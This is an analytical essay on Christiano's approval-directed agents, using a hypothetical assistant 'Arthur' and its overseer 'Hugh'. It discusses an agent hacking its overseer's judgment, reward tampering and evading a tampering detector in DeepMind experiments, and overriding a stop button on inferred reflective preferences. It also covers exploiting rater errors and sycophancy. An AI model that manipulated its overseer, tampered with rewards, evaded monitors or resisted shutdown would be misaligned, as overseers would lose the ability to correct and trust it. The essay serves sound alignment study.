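The commenter then asked about an argument that would convert any reader to an alien value system and to a very high opinion of Arthur. Would Arthur show it to Hugh? Christiano reduced the problem to two actions, NULL, which does nothing, and HACK, which corrupts Hugh's judgment. He gave no figures, but these fit his description:

| Who rates | Rating of NULL | Rating of HACK |
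|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hugh after the hack | 0.2 | 1.0 |

A one-step reward maximizer expects a reward of 0.9 if it does nothing, because Hugh will still be himself, and 1.0 if it hacks him, so it hacks him.

Arthur first predicts the probability p that it will hack Hugh, then uses p to estimate the rating of each action. It expects a rating of 0.9(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.9 − 0.7p for NULL and 0.1(1 − p) + 1.0p = 0.1 + 0.9p for HACK, so it expects HACK to be rated higher only if p is above one half. Christiano's comment swaps the two probabilities in the formula, which would make Arthur hack when it thought a hack unlikely. His conclusion that Arthur hacks only if it considers a hack likely enough matches the corrected formula.

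Arthur therefore does whatever it expected itself to do. If p is 0.1, it predicts 0.83 for NULL and 0.19 for HACK, so it leaves Hugh alone. If p is 0.9, it predicts 0.27 for NULL and 0.91 for HACK, so it hacks him. Christiano accepted that the belief could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, and said that lower-level parts of the agent would have to settle which belief it started from. This falls well short of Arthur making no effort to manipulate Hugh, although Arthur does lack AIXI's constant incentive to do so.

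Outsiders could exploit the same loop. Someone other than Hugh might get access to the terminal, and Arthur's behaviour could change as soon as it expects that person's ratings. In the essay's worst case, this change gives the intruder access. Christiano considered outsiders the main remaining weakness. The essay also lists two stranger possibilities. Arthur might decide that it is in a simulation run by someone who wants to steer it, or the simplest explanation of Hugh's ratings might be a program that imitates Hugh to influence Arthur.

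### Small actions and counterfactual ratings

Christiano put more weight on two other protections. One is to give Arthur so few options, each so small, that no single action could contain a plan for taking control. The other is the counterfactual rating, where Hugh rates an action as if Arthur had asked him about it instead of carrying it out. The hacked Hugh then never rates anything, so the bottom row of the table no longer applies. NULL scores 0.9 and HACK scores 0.1, whatever Arthur expects itself to do.

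*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Abram Demski, 2018) describes a more general form of this idea. An agent has an incentive to change its evaluator if it predicts what the evaluator will say, but not if it uses the current evaluator to assess its plans. *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* applies this to people as well as machines. In its example, Alex is proud of his honesty and admires someone who values honesty. He could trick his idol into praising him for it, but when he considers the trick, he imagines his idol being appalled, which counts against the plan. The post presents this as evidence that a capable mind can work this way, but acknowledges that it gives no method for building one. A machine would need billions of such judgments, so it would have to consult a learned imitation of Hugh, which might be wrong.

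Neither protection does much to stop Arthur from changing Hugh's opinions gradually. Arthur could do this over a hundred messages, each of which seems harmless enough to Hugh when he rates it, but by then Hugh has read all the earlier ones. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice summarizes Christiano's likely answer, which is that Arthur searches over single actions and so reaches a harmful result only if every step towards it gets a high rating. But this seems to depend on what counts as one action, and IssaRice notes that Christiano sometimes treats something as large as "help me stay in control" as a single action. Christiano accepted that using approval to judge whole plans would bring the problem back, but he thought it would then be easier to handle, because people could watch the plan unfold and take other precautions.

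### Decoupled approval

Six years later, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) presented a training method based on the counterfactual idea. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently and with the same probabilities. It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to its rating. If the action the agent carried out inflates the ratings, the higher rating goes to whichever action happened to be the query, so tampering earns no special reward.

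Uesato and colleagues proved that, on average, their policy-gradient version learns exactly as it would from honest ratings if tampering adds the same amount to every query's rating. Christiano's action X meets this condition because it raises all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2, but HACK violates it by raising its own rating by 0.9 and lowering NULL's by 0.7. The researchers acknowledge that such actions, which they call "self-aggrandizing," violate their assumption.

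In the NULL and HACK example, decoupling restores Arthur's formula. An agent that hacks with probability p receives an average rating of 0.9 − 0.7p when the query is NULL and 0.1 + 0.9p when it is HACK. Training therefore makes hacking rarer if p starts below 0.5 and more common if it starts above 0.5. The researchers suspected that a guarantee might still be possible if self-aggrandizing actions were rare enough at every step, but they did not prove one.

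They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The world stored each rating or reward as the distance between two blocks, so the agent could change the number by pushing a block.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
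| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it has nothing to gain, and agents trained with decoupled approval did so at the same rate. Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with approval of single steps. Agents trained on approval without decoupling still tampered when a block lay on their way to the apples, but they did not seek blocks out. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 26 to 12 per cent.

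The penalty for detected tampering failed because an agent trained against the detector learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time. This agent tampered without triggering the detector in 46 per cent of episodes, although the detector had worked well on an agent that had not trained against it.

In these experiments, a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards supplied the approval instead of a person, so the ratings were accurate except where the agent had tampered with them. Uesato and colleagues warned that people may find decoupled ratings harder to give, since they have to imagine the results of an action the agent never took.

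Google DeepMind's later method, *MONA*, also uses approval of single steps but does not rely on a separately drawn query. Its researchers say it trades multi-step reward hacking for single-step reward hacking, which they consider easier to address.

### When reading the proposal is enough

When a rating is counterfactual, Hugh isn't exposed to the action's effects, but he still has to learn what the action is. In the 2015 essay on Arbital, Christiano acknowledged that just looking at an action selected for its rating could sway Hugh, and said that some researchers considered this a deal-breaker.

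If HACK consists of showing Hugh an argument, he may have to read the argument to rate it. By the time he enters a number, the argument has changed his values, and he rates HACK 1.0, as in the bottom row of the table. Arthur could instead show him a description ("an argument that would change your values"), which he would rate 0.1. But someone would have to write an honest description, and Arthur gains from a misleading one.

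AI systems can now change minds through text conversation better than skilled people can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. They moved people's ratings by an average of 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and AI moved ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

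In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers who talked to them raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Whether people felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation, and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones.

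Hugh could therefore protect himself by allowing Arthur only short proposals, delivered slowly, much as Christiano wanted small actions. But he would also get less information. If Arthur can write only fifty words about a forty-page insurance policy, it may not have room to mention the exclusion on page 31.

AI's influence on people's views also fades with time, though probably too late to protect Hugh's ratings. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the effect of AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A rating that Hugh enters straight after reading would carry the whole effect into the training data.

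These experiments differ from Hugh's situation. The researchers instructed the systems to persuade, and participants gave opinions on policy rather than rating a proposed action. Nobody argued the other side, whereas learner B would in Christiano's A/B procedure. But the experiments still give reason to doubt that a person who reads a proposal carefully will rate it on its merits.

### Reported approval and real approval

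Hugh can also be wrong without any influence from Arthur. He would have rated the insurance policy 0.7 after skimming the summary, but he rated it 0.2 once he knew about the exclusion. In his 2014 essay, Christiano calls the number Hugh enters "reported approval" and contrasts it with "real approval", which he does not define. Here, the 0.7 is reported approval, and the 0.2 is closer to real approval.

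Christiano hoped to stop Arthur from exploiting such mistakes by making its thinking approval-directed too. To choose a policy, Arthur has to decide which ones to examine and what to calculate about each. If it takes whatever mental steps lead to a high rating, it has good reason to search for policies whose worst clauses come after page 30, where Hugh usually stops reading. An internally approval-directed Arthur first predicts how Hugh would rate that search. Hugh would rate it very low, so Arthur never runs it. Arthur may therefore never find the bad policy, even though Hugh would have rated that policy 0.7.

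Predicting Hugh's opinion of a step takes further steps, so the agent seems to need an endless series of ratings. Christiano replied that the series stops where the program simply follows its instructions or a learned rule of thumb, as it does in a goal-directed program. A commenter doubted that this helped, since each level of the program could solve the problem for the level above but then face the same problem itself. Christiano thought trouble would arise only if something goal-directed lay beneath the lowest approval-directed level.

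The rules of thumb at the bottom therefore matter a great deal. Suppose Arthur has learned to favour long policies because Hugh tends to miss their exclusions and rates them well. Arthur then takes advantage of Hugh's mistake without searching for it, and Hugh has no suspicious step to disapprove of.

The 2015 essay sets out two standards for such internal decisions. The agent can choose whatever most improves V(a), the operator's considered opinion of its final action. Or each internal decision can have its own V, which ranks the possible steps directly. Christiano preferred separate rankings where they were practical, but warned that if the rules for applying them were too crude, the agent might in effect go back to optimizing for the final rating.

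He did not think even this would be dangerous, because a bad final action would get a low score. That is true of V, which measures what the operator would think after reflecting, but it is much less reliable when Hugh enters the score after skimming a summary.

Christiano wrote in 2014 that the most important question for further work was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goals inside it. In the discussion that followed, he said his largest concern was whether approved behaviour at a low level would lead to approved behaviour overall.

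### Searching for high ratings

An objection from 2022 applies to any agent that aims for a high score from an evaluator, however wise the evaluator is. Suppose a mother wants her son to work hard. A trick that only makes him look busy is useless to him if he cares about working hard, but if he cares about her judgment that he works hard, the trick is as good as the work and often easier. The agent in the objection likewise has a reason to look for plans that its evaluator rates too highly.

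The evaluator doesn't have to exist. For example, an agent could look for plans that Albert Einstein would have overrated, even though it cannot influence him. The objection therefore also applies to Christiano's original rule, where nobody enters a rating and tampering is impossible.

A wider search increases the danger. Suppose Hugh badly overrates one proposal in a thousand, and rates each of these above any good proposal. If Arthur considers ten proposals at random, the chance that it finds and picks an overrated one is about 1 per cent. With a thousand proposals the chance is 63 per cent, and with ten thousand it is almost 100 per cent. The critic accepted that the danger is modest if the agent has only a few possible actions, which supports Christiano's first protection. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, the critic expected a smart agent to find actions that fool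 the overseer.

One answer from defenders, which IssaRice attributes to Christiano, is that the overseer should be much smarter than the agent in training, which makes problems easier to detect. A catastrophic action should also look obviously bad to such an overseer. A smarter overseer lowers the error rate in the example above but does not remove the errors, and a long enough search will still find some.

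Another defender questioned whether the alternative is any safer, since training can also give the boy slightly wrong values. He might come to love difficulty instead of achievement, and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Any agent that plans also relies on an internal estimate of how its plans will turn out, and a plan can exploit an error in that estimate. On this view, safety depends on how often the evaluator detects that a plan would exploit its errors.

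The critic answered that the two agents would learn different habits. An agent rewarded for high scores over many years would learn to study its evaluator, while an agent that cared about the work itself would have no history of succeeding that way. The defender replied that anyone making such a comparison has to explain how each agent acquired its motives, and that the original objection had left this out. They did not reach agreement, though both expected either approach to be hard. The critic thought relying on an evaluator would be much harder.

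The objection is about what an agent wants, so it doesn't apply to ratings that people only use in training. A person can reward Arthur for good bookings without Arthur coming to care about the rewards. But the objection does apply to an agent that follows Christiano's rule exactly, because that agent picks the action with the highest predicted rating. Christiano could still hope that internal approval-direction would keep the search away from Hugh's mistakes.

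### An apathetic Hugh

Christiano also argued that approval-direction seems to "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions only superficially, Arthur will behave half-heartedly rather than aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. People will soon notice this. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it.

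This is convincing if apathy makes Hugh's ratings uninformative. If he gives everything 0.5, Arthur has no reason to prefer one insurance policy to another, and the results will be obviously poor. But people who judge superficially usually still prefer whatever looks good at a glance. An Arthur that predicts such ratings well will choose the policy with the most attractive summary. Hugh would notice the mistake only by reading further, which he is too apathetic to do.

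Wen and colleagues' results were much closer to this second case, because training on hurried raters' approval made the models more convincing when they were wrong.

Part of Christiano's claim still holds. If Arthur chooses each action only for its rating, Arthur does not plan to stop Hugh from rating more carefully next month. When Hugh starts paying attention again and reads the policy, he can enter a rating of 0.2, and Arthur will adjust. Whether this counts as failing gracefully depends on what Arthur did in the meantime, since Hugh can cancel an insurance policy more easily than he can undo an operation.

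Christiano noted a more serious exception. If Hugh accidentally specified the wrong overseer, and it was intelligent and had aims of its own, it would approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh so that he wouldn't find the error and end its influence. Christiano thought this unlikely, because a failed attempt to describe Hugh would probably not happen to describe another equally capable mind. But a Hugh whom someone had manipulated would be such an overseer, even if the specification contained no mistake.

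He suggested one precaution that also helps when Arthur misunderstands Hugh. In high-stakes situations, Hugh should sometimes give the highest rating to consulting the real Hugh, even if Arthur already knows what he wants. Arthur then learns to ask whenever the stakes are high, including when it is sure of the answer but wrong. The precaution can fail if Hugh is apathetic, because he may say yes without reading the question.

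### Selecting agents by their behaviour

These arguments assume that developers can build an agent that follows the approval rule. Christiano gave three reasons for his early doubt that black-box search could produce one. First, there was very little data on what people approve of. Second, developers would have no control over the agent's internal workings, and he expected the search to favour agents whose goal was to maximize whatever measure of approval-directedness the developers used. Third, an agent that earned high reported approval in every test might not do so elsewhere, just as humans do not reliably maximize reproductive success even though evolution selected them for it.

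He pointed out that the shortage of data, and especially the failure to generalize, would also be problems for anyone using such a search to produce an agent with a particular goal. The worry about controlling the agent's internal behaviour is the most directly relevant to approval-direction. If the search produces an agent whose goal is high ratings, it will look for Hugh's mistakes, and it will have no approval-directed thinking to stop it.

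In the note retracting this doubt, Christiano added that his main priority was now to handle such searches or understand exactly what stood in the way. He didn't answer the three reasons one by one. Developers have since collected a great many human ratings, which addresses much of the first reason, but they can't tell what an agent has learned to want by collecting more.

In another note in the republished essay, Christiano writes that he had come to believe he could aim for systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, which he considered most similar to the version of Arthur that learns from examples. In that version, approval[T](a) means whatever somebody eventually types into Hugh's terminal, and it was the version he had been least comfortable with in 2014.

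## The dispute over stated and reflective preferences

The rating Hugh enters today may differ from the one he would give after more thought, and Arthur cannot always follow both. In September 2019, several commenters on *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) pressed Christiano to say which rating he meant. The post is about whether people whose AI systems serve them could keep up with AI systems that serve nobody.

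Christiano imagines that an AI with its own aims controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. He assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to gain lasting influence, people with similar resources could use a matching strategy to gain about as much, and could decide later how to use that influence. If people then split into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, they should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. But this works only if their own AI systems are as good as the rival AI at recognizing what is worth having.

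### The charge of equivocation

Wei Dai doubted that such systems could also be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them and switch them off. In his June 2017 post *Corrigibility*, Christiano had used the word broadly, for an AI that also keeps people informed and in control of their resources. He argued that an act-based agent would be corrigible without a special mechanism, because it follows "our short-term preferences", and one of these is that it should be corrigible.

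Dai replied that people make all kinds of mistakes that an ideal strategist would avoid. Dai argued that an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that plans far ahead for what its user really wants, especially if other AIs are ready to exploit them.

Christiano answered that by a short-term preference he meant something like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of the company", or better still, "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". He didn't mean something like "start a car company" from a user who has heard that car companies are profitable.

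Dai found this hard to reconcile with the three kinds of agent in Arbital's *Act based agents*. A narrow value learner, for example, pursues short-term goals that aren't very different from the user's, though it may correct errors the user would recognize. Acquiring flexible influence is a much broader aim than booking an appointment.

Dai therefore suspected that the vagueness of "short-term preferences" let Christiano use a narrow meaning to argue for safety and a broad one to argue for competitiveness. Dai thought this was probably unintentional, but had repeatedly asked Christiano to define the term.

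In the dental case, the narrow reading might be that Hugh wants an appointment on Thursday at three. If Arthur follows this wish, it can do little harm, but it won't notice that Hugh's insurer is about to stop covering crowns. On the broad reading, Hugh wants to keep his teeth healthy for as little money as possible. Arthur can then change Hugh's insurer, move his savings and book treatment he has never heard of, which makes it more useful but harder to supervise. Each reading supports one of the two arguments, but a writer who needs both conclusions about the same agent has to use the same reading for both.

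### Preferences-as-elicited and preferences-on-reflection

Christiano replied that the most important distinction was instead between preferences-as-elicited, which are what a person says they want when asked, and preferences-on-reflection, which are what they would want after an idealized process of thought. These correspond to elicited approval and approval on reflection, but they also cover things that nobody has asked the person to rate. Christiano usually used "preference" to mean preference-on-reflection.

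He argued that his account of corrigibility made no sense otherwise. A user can't always tell whether they are in control, so an AI that only satisfied their stated opinion would not protect their control. If Arthur hid some of Hugh's bank statements, for example, Hugh might sincerely say that he was in control of his money. Hiding the statements violates Hugh's preference for control only if that preference is defined by what he would say once he knew about them.

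A chess program such as DeepMind's AlphaZero shows how a preference can be both short-term and reflective. Its neural network suggests moves without looking ahead, and a search then examines how the game might continue. Suppose the network strongly favours capturing a pawn, but the search finds that the capture would win only 35 per cent of the time and a quiet rook move 58 per cent. The program's initial preference is for the capture and its reflective preference is for the rook move, but both are short-term because they concern only the next move. Unlimited search would give the true chance of winning after every move, and there are many degrees of reflection between no search and that limit.

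The comparison with AlphaZero leaves out the difficulty that Hugh might come to want different things if he thought for long enough. AlphaZero's objective is still to win, however long it searches.

### Six meanings of "short"

Issa Rice was still confused and listed six ways a preference could be short or long. Rice guessed which ones Christiano had in mind and asked him to correct the list.

| What varies | "Short" | "Long" | Rice's guess | Christiano's reply |
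|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The near future | The distant future | Short, except when the AI has to gather resources | Short |
| What guides the agent | The human's estimate of the next action's value | A goal for the future | Short | Short |
| Reflection | The person as they are now | The person after long deliberation | Long, with the AI predicting the result | "Short" implies nothing here; "on reflection" means long |
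| Search | Misses interesting consequences | Finds them | Long | A separate matter of how well the AI optimizes |
| De dicto or de re | De dicto | De re | Short | A separate matter; an AI could optimize the same preferences in either sense |
| Understanding | The human can follow the reasons unaided | The human can evaluate the reasons with AI assistants | Long | Neither; he did not use this distinction |

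The fifth row uses the philosophical terms "de dicto" and "de re". Suppose Hugh wants a booking for Thursday, but Arthur believes he wants Friday. If Arthur aims at "whatever Hugh wants" (de dicto), it books Friday and will change the booking when it learns he wants Thursday. If it aims at the particular thing Hugh wants (de re), it books Thursday, but might keep that booking after Hugh changes his mind.

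About the last row, Christiano added that a human with AI help might be a reasonable way to learn someone's preferences-on-reflection. He regarded this as a hypothesis, not a definition of those preferences.

Abram Demski questioned the first row. People like the taste of junk food and avoid it mainly because of its later effects. An AI that served only their preferences about the near future would conclude that they wanted junk food, however carefully they reflected. Similarly, an Arthur that considered only Hugh's comfort this week would never send him to the dentist.

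Christiano said he meant preferences about what happens soon, based partly on what that leads to later. Hugh's short-term preference is to see the dentist this week because next year he will be glad he went. Christiano acknowledged that this makes the first row almost the same as the second. He also thought the difference between short-term and long-term preferences mattered little for an AI that could estimate preferences-on-reflection perfectly. It matters when the estimate is imperfect, because the two kinds of AI then make different mistakes.

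Rice also worried about people who disagree with their reflective selves. Christiano had said that users should not expect to be unhappy with an AI's corrigibility if their reflective selves would be happy with it. But reflection is meant to change people's minds, so an AI that follows a user's reflective preferences will often displease the present user.

Christiano responded by changing the term again. He said it might be better to speak of "actual preferences", defined as those for which he would rather have an AI that satisfied them than any other kind. Idealized reflection might not reveal them, for instance if his reflective self turned out to be selfish and opposed to his present values. He still thought reflection was the best available method, because any better one could become part of the process of reflection.

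This protects the ideal from Rice's objection but makes it less informative. If Hugh's reflective self can be wrong about what Hugh actually prefers, predicting his reflective rating is no longer enough to determine what Arthur should do. Christiano acknowledged that there was no real "ground truth definition" to use instead.

### A training step and the finished system

Christiano also said that Dai had compared different systems. Imitation, approval-direction and narrow value learning were "not intended to exceed the overseer's capabilities". He saw them as three candidates for the distillation step of iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a training scheme that grew out of bootstrapping. In that step, developers train a new system to imitate the decisions of an overseer with AI assistants, but quickly and with little computation. The new system then becomes the assistant in the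 next round.

The AI that people finally deploy would learn from an even smarter AI, which would judge resources using everything a rival knew about them. Suppose a rival buys a patent that will become valuable in ten years. If Hugh doesn't see why the patent matters, an Arthur trained only on his ratings will pass it over. A later Arthur, trained on the approval of an overseer that understands the patent, will try to buy it. Each Arthur is limited by its overseer, but the limit rises with each round.

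The narrow descriptions now apply to a training step and the broad ones to the finished product, so they no longer directly contradict each other. But much of the reassurance in the earlier essays came from the narrow descriptions. Hugh can judge a dental booking but not the patent, so the patent's safety depends on whether every round of training preserved his interests.

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano had given a reason to expect this. An agent that has only roughly learned its overseer's preferences still knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve, so it will try to build successors that match those preferences more closely. He compared such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps correct themselves, rather than along a balance beam. He acknowledged that some small changes to a mind would still throw it off course, and that a large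 enough drift in values could destroy the tendency to self-correct.

Dai asked what the deployed AI would do. Unlike a rival with a fixed goal, an act-based agent has no such goal to plan backwards from. Christiano said the agent would pursue the kinds of resources "that the user thinks are valuable", without drawbacks the user would consider serious.

Dai asked what would happen if the user didn't realize that something was valuable, such as a reputation, a strategic location or a technology that takes years to develop. Christiano replied that a user who understood their argument would expect the rival's resources to be more useful, and so would want the AI to seek the same ones. Dai thought this was too abstract to help, because someone playing chess against a much stronger AI may know that it is taking better positions and still have no way to respond except to hand every decision to an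 AI that aims directly at winning. That AI would no longer be following the player's preferences about how to play.

Christiano had already said that he would not have much time to continue, and this part of the discussion ended there. His phrase "the user thinks" sounds like a stated preference, although he had said he meant reflective ones. If the phrase refers to reflective preferences, the AI would follow what the user would think after learning what the rival knows. That answers Dai's question about unnoticed resources but requires the AI to predict the opinions of someone much better informed than any actual user.

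### Which person?

Christiano's texts vary in who the overseer is, as well as in how long the overseer thinks. In the 2014 essay on Arbital, the overseer is Hugh, but Christiano also writes of what "the user" approves of and what "we" most approve of. In the 2015 essay on Arbital, the judge is "the human operator", and Christiano notes that a formal definition of V(a) would have to define the operator as well as reflection. In his example about attacks, an owner gives the agent its rewards. In *Act-based agents*, users can delegate their responsibility to people they trust, "e.g. Google engineers". *Corrigibility* refers at different points to the overseer's preferences, the user's and "ours".

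Hugh is all of these people when he builds Arthur to book his own dental appointments. Suppose instead that he rents Arthur from a company that employs Olga to rate Arthur's actions. Arthur can book an ordinary filling, which everyone rates 0.5, or one with sedation for £200 extra.

- Hugh is terrified of drills and would rate the sedation 0.9.
- Olga isn't afraid of drills. If she rates the sedation as if she were the patient, she gives it 0.2.
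- If she rates it by what she thinks Hugh wants, but doesn't know about his fear, she gives it 0.4.
- If she knows about his fear, she gives it 0.8.

Arthur books the sedation if it follows Hugh or a well-informed Olga who is judging for him, and otherwise books the ordinary filling. More reflection would help Olga in the third case by giving her time to ask about Hugh's fears. It wouldn't help in the second, because however long she thought, she would still be considering what she herself wants from a dentist rather than what Hugh wants.

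In reply to Rice, Dai asked whether the "hypothetical human" in Christiano's account was an end user judging by their own wants or an overseer judging what the end user wants. Dai also asked whether it was only a metaphor for some deliberation spread over many people, or not recognizably human at all. Christiano's reply to Rice's list didn't address these questions. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said that "corrigible" is short for "corrigible by X", where X could be a particular physical human. He also said he had no strong view about whether an AI should be corrigible to the user or to something else, such as a hypothetical version of the user who is more secure. Dai did not understand the purpose of that distinction.

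Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* later collected what the discussions had settled. According to one entry, which cites a comment and a talk by Christiano, the AI would try to satisfy a combination of preferences from the end user, the developer or overseer, and perhaps law enforcement or other government agencies. Dai concluded that it was "very misleading" to call such an AI corrigible to the user, since it probably wouldn't let the user modify most aspects of it.

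The entry doesn't explain how to combine the preferences. If Arthur gave equal weight to Hugh's 0.9 for the sedation and Olga's 0.2, the average would be 0.55 and Arthur would book it. If Olga's rating counted twice as much as Hugh's, the average would be 0.43 and Arthur wouldn't. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides whether Arthur books the sedation, which makes that person another candidate for the overseer.

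Some AIs cannot be corrigible to the people they serve. In the comments on *Corrigibility*, one participant considered an AI that enforces a treaty between two parties. If either party could correct it, that party could release itself from the treaty. The participant imagined letting a judiciary correct the AI instead, but noted that somebody would have to design the judiciary, which would raise the same questions.

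The 2026 post *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* further loosens the link between approval and an actual person. In the comments, the writer observes that people can take pride in acting in ways that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, though neither can supervise them. A commenter objects that if imagined approval drifts from what is actually good, no feedback will correct it. Hugh, by contrast, can at least complain when he dislikes a result.

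### When the user says stop

A request to shut down forces a choice between the stated and the reflective preference. Suppose Arthur is moving Hugh to a new dental insurer. Arthur has cancelled the old policy and is about to sign the new one when Hugh misreads an email, becomes alarmed and presses the stop button. If Hugh thought for an hour, he would see that stopping now leaves him uninsured, and would tell Arthur to finish.

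In *Corrigibility*, Christiano wrote that an act-based agent turns off when the overseer presses the button "because that's what the overseer prefers". Dai pointed out that if these preferences are reflective, Arthur will act against Hugh's attempt to stop it whenever it believes, rightly or wrongly, that Hugh would on reflection want it to continue. Arthur would then not be corrigible in the original sense used by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which requires an AI to at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.

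Christiano answered that being corrigible is different from satisfying someone's reflective preferences. Whether an act-based agent is corrigible depends on what people would want on reflection, and they might not want a corrigible agent. Even "shut down" and "remain in control" have to mean what the user would mean by them after reflection. But he added that developers might want to enforce corrigibility in every case for robustness, even against those preferences.

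| What Arthur follows | What it does | The main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh's command | Stops | Hugh is uninsured until he changes his mind |
| What Hugh would think of the insurance on reflection | Signs the policy | Arthur ignores the button whenever it misjudges his reflective opinion |
| What Hugh would think on reflection about obeying the button | Probably stops | Arthur may misjudge this too |
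| An enforced rule to obey the button | Stops | The rule applies even when Hugh would regret it |

The third row matters because Hugh's reflective opinion of the insurance doesn't settle what he would want Arthur to do about the button. After an hour's thought, he might agree that stopping was a mistake and still want an agent that always stops when told to, because he can't tell in advance when Arthur will be right. If Arthur understood this, it would turn off even though its judgment about the insurance was better than Hugh's.

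Christiano thought that an AI which decided not to be corrigible should be right on average, provided it was well calibrated and understood people well enough to follow the discussion he was having. A well-calibrated AI is right 95 per cent of the time when it is 95 per cent confident. Suppose that ignoring the button has a value of 1 to Hugh if he would approve on reflection and −10 if he wouldn't. Arthur should then ignore the button only when more than 10/11 (about 91 per cent) sure that Hugh would approve. At 95 per cent, the expected value is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. But if Arthur is right only 80 per cent of the time when it is 95 per cent sure, the expected value is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and Hugh would be better off with an agent that always stopped.

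So the defence depends on calibration in exactly the cases where Hugh can no longer correct the agent. It also averages over cases, which offers little reassurance if an error is irreversible.

Christiano listed three possible outcomes if corrigibility is easy to learn: the agent behaves corrigibly, does something its users would consider even better on reflection, or makes a predictable mistake about their preferences. He hoped that a sufficiently smart agent would avoid such a mistake by understanding arguments like his. Dai replied that learning what people want now isn't enough. He said the agent also has to learn how they would reflect, start from an accurate picture of their present state of mind, and identify the right person rather than, for instance, a user in an alien simulation. Christiano agreed that the agent still had to be trying to do the right thing, and called getting this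 wrong "the main way that you are going to fail".

### Clarification or revision

For the approval rule itself, Christiano's 2019 answer is mostly a clarification, because his 2014 rule and V(a) both already referred to a judgment after reflection. That reflection is the rule's main condition, so the original Arthur does not simply follow whatever Hugh happens to say, except that the version of Arthur that learns from examples does follow the numbers Hugh enters.

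For act-based agents, the answer looks more like a revision. In *Act-based agents*, Christiano wrote that these systems have only as much foresight as their users, and that "in some sense this is why they are robust". If people can't see how an action helps them reach their goals, the agent doesn't take it. An AI that acquires resources because a much smarter overseer values them fits this description only if "people" includes everyone's AI assistants. Users in the essay can rely on such assistants, but as Dai noticed, the essay describes complete systems that people use. It doesn't present those systems as steps in training something stronger.

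Dai's list records a similar change in the meaning of "act-based". The term once meant a simple AI that tries to act as a human would, but by 2019 most people used it for an AI that satisfies short-term preferences-on-reflection. Dai remarked that this no longer seemed particularly act-based. Christiano had said that he never used "narrow" and "short-term" interchangeably, but when Dai quoted *Act-based agents* to him, he agreed that he had done so there and apologized for the confusion.

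*Corrigibility* provides the best support for Dai's suspicion about the safety argument. Christiano argues there that an agent does not need a very accurate model of people to predict that they want their robot to turn off when they press the button. He adds that, for an approval-directed agent, people's answers to questions of the form "how happy would you be if I did a?" represent their preferences. Both remarks fit stated preferences, which are comparatively easy to predict and check. Yet in the same post he warns about agents whose idea of the overseer's values differs slightly from what the overseer "would conclude upon reflection".

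He could reply that the wish to keep control is so basic that it survives reflection, and that the easy and hard predictions therefore agree. That is plausible for most occasions when Hugh might press the button. It is least certain when Arthur has a good argument that Hugh would change his mind, and a more capable Arthur will have such arguments more often.

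## How the sycophancy objection uses gaps in the specification

Hugh tells Arthur that his tooth stopped hurting last week, so it must have healed and he can cancel the dentist. Arthur knows that pain can also stop because the nerve has died, in which case the tooth still needs treatment. Today Hugh would rate an agreeing reply 0.8 and a correction 0.5, but after an hour's reading he would rate them 0.1 and 0.9. If Arthur follows today's ratings, it will agree with Hugh.

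Researchers call it sycophancy when a model wins human approval in unwanted ways. Assistants that learn from human ratings often do this, which suggests an objection to approval-direction.

### The argument and its sources

The objection has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Developers train assistants to give whichever reply a rater would score highest, which is roughly Arthur's rule.
2. These assistants are sycophantic.
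3. Sycophancy takes no long-term planning, because agreeing with Hugh pays off within a single reply.
4. So an agent that chooses one approved action at a time can still win approval dishonestly.

If the sycophancy objection is right, it weakens one of Christiano's main reasons for thinking the design safe. An Arthur that considers only its next action has no reason to try to take over Hugh's terminal, but it can tell him that his tooth has healed without controlling the terminal. But the objection assumes that the ratings behind today's assistants are the kind Christiano had in mind. He left so much about the overseer open that a critic can often find a passage that fits this assumption.

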